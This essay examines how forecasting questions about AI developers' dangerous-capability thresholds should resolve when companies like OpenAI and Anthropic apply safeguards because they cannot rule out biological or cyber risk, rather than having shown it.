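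Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work.

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* concludes that the system performed similarly to past models like o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had placed o3 below High in April, so the label changed much more than most of the scores did, partly because OpenAI had decided to count small improvements together.

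The announcements about Astra, a later OpenAI model, show a company moving from failing to rule out a danger to affirming it. They concern Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy:

- On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments.
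- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold.
- On 1 September, after more tests, it wrote in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) that "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold. By this it meant that a suitably equipped Astra could discover new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance.

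OpenAI acted before September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the August statement prompted the company to expand safety testing and pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

### "Reports", "treats as" and "has shown"

These statements would settle some questions and not others, depending on the verb in the question. For example, one question might ask whether a developer "reports" that a model is at a danger level, another whether the developer "treats" a model "as" being at that level, and a third whether anyone "has shown" that a model is at that level.

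| Statement | "Reports" | "Treats as" | "Has shown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No, if read strictly | Yes | No |
| OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025 | Disputable | Yes | No |
| OpenAI on Astra, 7 and 18 August 2026 | No | Disputable | No |
| OpenAI on Astra, 1 September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Depends on the evidence required |

The word "reports" causes the most trouble. Anthropic said outright that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, so a strict reader would answer No. OpenAI's wording for ChatGPT agent is harder to classify, because "treat this launch as High capability" can mean that OpenAI rated it High or only acted as though it had. Fortune (2025) described ChatGPT agent as the first product OpenAI "has classified" as High for biological risk, and an OpenAI researcher used the same verb. If press reports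 count as evidence, this could be enough for a Yes, even though nobody had found anything that wasn't already in OpenAI's system card.

"Treats as" works well when a developer announces a level and applies its safeguards. The phrase is less clear for Astra in early August, when OpenAI had tightened security but not yet assigned the level. A writer could avoid this ambiguity by naming the step that counts, such as a formal designation or the use of every safeguard the policy requires at that level.

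"Has shown" is the strictest wording, and none of the precautionary statements would satisfy it. The September statement might, if a developer's considered judgement counts. If the question requires a public demonstration, forecasters would have to look elsewhere. AISI's Zero Energy test later in the year is strong evidence of Astra's hacking ability, but it used a single simulated network with a misconfigured router, whereas OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to many well-protected systems.

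### The survey question about High CBRN risk

AI Digest's survey from the winter of 2024–25 included a "reports" question on whether OpenAI would report an AI system as having a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" (that is, before safeguards) by 31 December 2025. The median forecast was 30%.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the policy that the question depended on. The new policy had a category for biological and chemical capabilities but no longer had one for CBRN as a whole. In May, Binksmith and colleagues therefore expected to mark the question ambiguous. They also noted that OpenAI's newest models, o3 and o4-mini, were below High even in the new category. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 over the next three months, and Epoch AI's final table lists the answer as Yes.

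Epoch AI defers to the survey's own page for the reasons behind the survey's resolutions, though it remarks that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, "seems to have met this bar". AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that Eli Lifland was in charge of resolution decisions. He was also one of the three organisers who had expected an ambiguous result. The most likely explanation is that he came to accept the biological and chemical category as the successor to CBRN, and to count "treat as High" as a report of High.

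That reading is reasonable because the question was about what OpenAI would report, and OpenAI did apply its High label. But No was also defensible, since OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence that either model met the definition of High. The ambiguous result that the organisers first expected was defensible too, because the old score no longer existed. On Metaculus's Baseline score, a steady forecast of 30% would score about −74 points for Yes, +49 for No and 0 if the question were annulled. How one phrase was interpreted would therefore have affected a forecaster's score more than most disagreements about biology.

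Metaculus hosted its own copy, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), which at different times showed a community forecast of 27% from six people and 40% from nine. Metaculus resolved its copies of the survey's cybersecurity and model autonomy questions Yes, but both had been settled before OpenAI changed its policy. No public ruling on the CBRN copy was known as of December 2026. Metaculus's administrators are not bound by the survey's answer, so the same question could resolve differently on the two sites.

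### Did the Yes show that forecasters had underestimated uplift?

Epoch AI considers whether forecasters overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report dangerous capabilities, but concludes that this can't be the full explanation because the same reluctance would apply to every risk area. It gives more weight to the possibility that forecasters did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with CBRN threats, an expectation that "turned out wrong".

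OpenAI's own wording doesn't support so firm a conclusion. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it said it lacked definitive evidence of such help. It was still using cautious phrasing in 2026, when it described GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model it was "treating as High" in biology and cybersecurity. A Yes based on such a statement shows only that OpenAI could no longer confidently rule out uplift for novices, not that novices get it.

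The argument about reluctance also leaves out that a company can be more cautious in some areas than in others. OpenAI judged ChatGPT agent's hacking ability comparable to o3's and kept its rating there below High. The agent's biology results were also close to o3's on many tests, but OpenAI took the precautionary approach in that area. Forecasters could have been right about how much models helped novices and still not foreseen that OpenAI would lower the standard of proof for biology.

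Epoch AI's explanation may still be partly right. The outside experts expected substantial uplift for people with some laboratory experience, and OpenAI had warned before ChatGPT agent that its models were close to helping novices. The Yes is some evidence of uplift, but its strength depends on how often OpenAI would have made the same declaration about a harmless model. Suppose it would do so 70% of the time without uplift and 95% of the time with it, the same rates at which the named body failed to rule out uplift in the earlier example. Someone who had put 30% on uplift should then move to 37%.

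### Questions about later thresholds

The same uncertainty affects questions that are still open. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) concerns CBRN-4, a level Anthropic defined in terms of substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. Three forecasters put the date at October 2027. On a literal reading, a precautionary declaration would not count, because being unable to rule out that a model has reached a level is different from reporting that it has. But given how the survey question ended, forecasters can't be confident that an administrator will read this one literally.

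The corresponding question about Google is Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025). Its only forecaster expected Google to report the first level of CBRN uplift after June 2036, but the answer could be as early as 2025 if the precautions Google took over biological weapons that year count as a report.

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025) has the same problem over a shorter period. It opened on 1 July 2025, and its single forecaster expected the first High rating for biological and chemical capability in April 2026. If treating a model as High counts as reporting that rating, the answer was 17 July 2025.

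Some writers on Manifold have been more explicit about what must be proved. *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* requires a clear public disclosure that Anthropic has trained a model and "found it to qualify". Claude Opus 4 would not meet that standard if the judge accepted Anthropic's own account. The question resolves N/A after six months if Anthropic adopts a policy that would prevent the disclosure.

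Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* relies on Metaculus's background text, which explains that Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold, CBRN-3. The text does not make clear how the question should resolve if Anthropic activates ASL-4 protections for the same kind of reason. By 2025 Anthropic was using ASL numbers for sets of safeguards and CBRN numbers for capabilities, so a model could "reach ASL-4" as a precaution without anyone finding that it had reached CBRN-4.

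A question from the forecasting company FutureSearch about Anthropic's next tier resolves Yes on either a formal statement that a model has crossed a threshold or the activation of equivalent safeguards. This removes the dispute over precautionary declarations, but a Yes could then mean two different things. Other disputes remain. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on expected progress and overall acceleration instead of the observed abilities of its current models. Anthropic did not name a model, and FutureSearch did not think the statement was enough for a Yes.

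FutureSearch's question also refers to a biological and chemical threshold called CB-2, not CBRN-4. Metaculus's question about CBRN-4 stays open until 2036, and developers may rename or redefine their thresholds several times before then. A question's writer can either use the definition as it stood on a certain date and appoint someone to apply it, as Manifold's question about OpenAI does, or say how similar a new category must be to count as the old one's successor. Without such a rule, a developer could change the question's answer by reorganising its policy.

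### Precaution as a decision and as evidence

Acting without proof makes sense when failing to act could do much more harm than acting unnecessarily. Suppose safeguards cost a developer 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units if the model gave uplift. The developer should apply them whenever it puts the probability of uplift above 1%. At 5%, it would expect to lose 5 units without the safeguards, five times what they cost. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent for this reason, as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies require.

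A forecaster who agrees with the developer's 5% estimate should still forecast 5% on whether the model gives uplift, however strongly she supports the safeguards. A declaration shows only that the developer's estimate is at or above the probability at which it decides to act, and outsiders rarely know whether that threshold is closer to 5% or 50%.

A declaration can still contain useful information. Developers run tests that they don't publish, and safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so a company has some reason not to declare a danger lightly. But it may also like the publicity that comes with a powerful model, or fear being blamed if it says nothing and someone gets hurt. With Astra, the developer followed a precautionary statement with a positive one 25 days later. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was cautious but openly admitted that it lacked definitive evidence. Two cases are far too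 few to estimate how often a "cannot rule out" becomes a finding.

Counting a precaution as proof of uplift could also make developers less cautious. If every "cannot rule out" statement led to headlines that a company's model helps terrorists, and to forecasting questions being resolved that way, the company's lawyers might advise it to say nothing until it had definitive evidence. Question writers can reduce that pressure by asking about safeguards and uplift separately. "Will OpenAI apply High safeguards to a new model?" can then resolve Yes while "Has a controlled trial shown that the model helps novices?" stays open.
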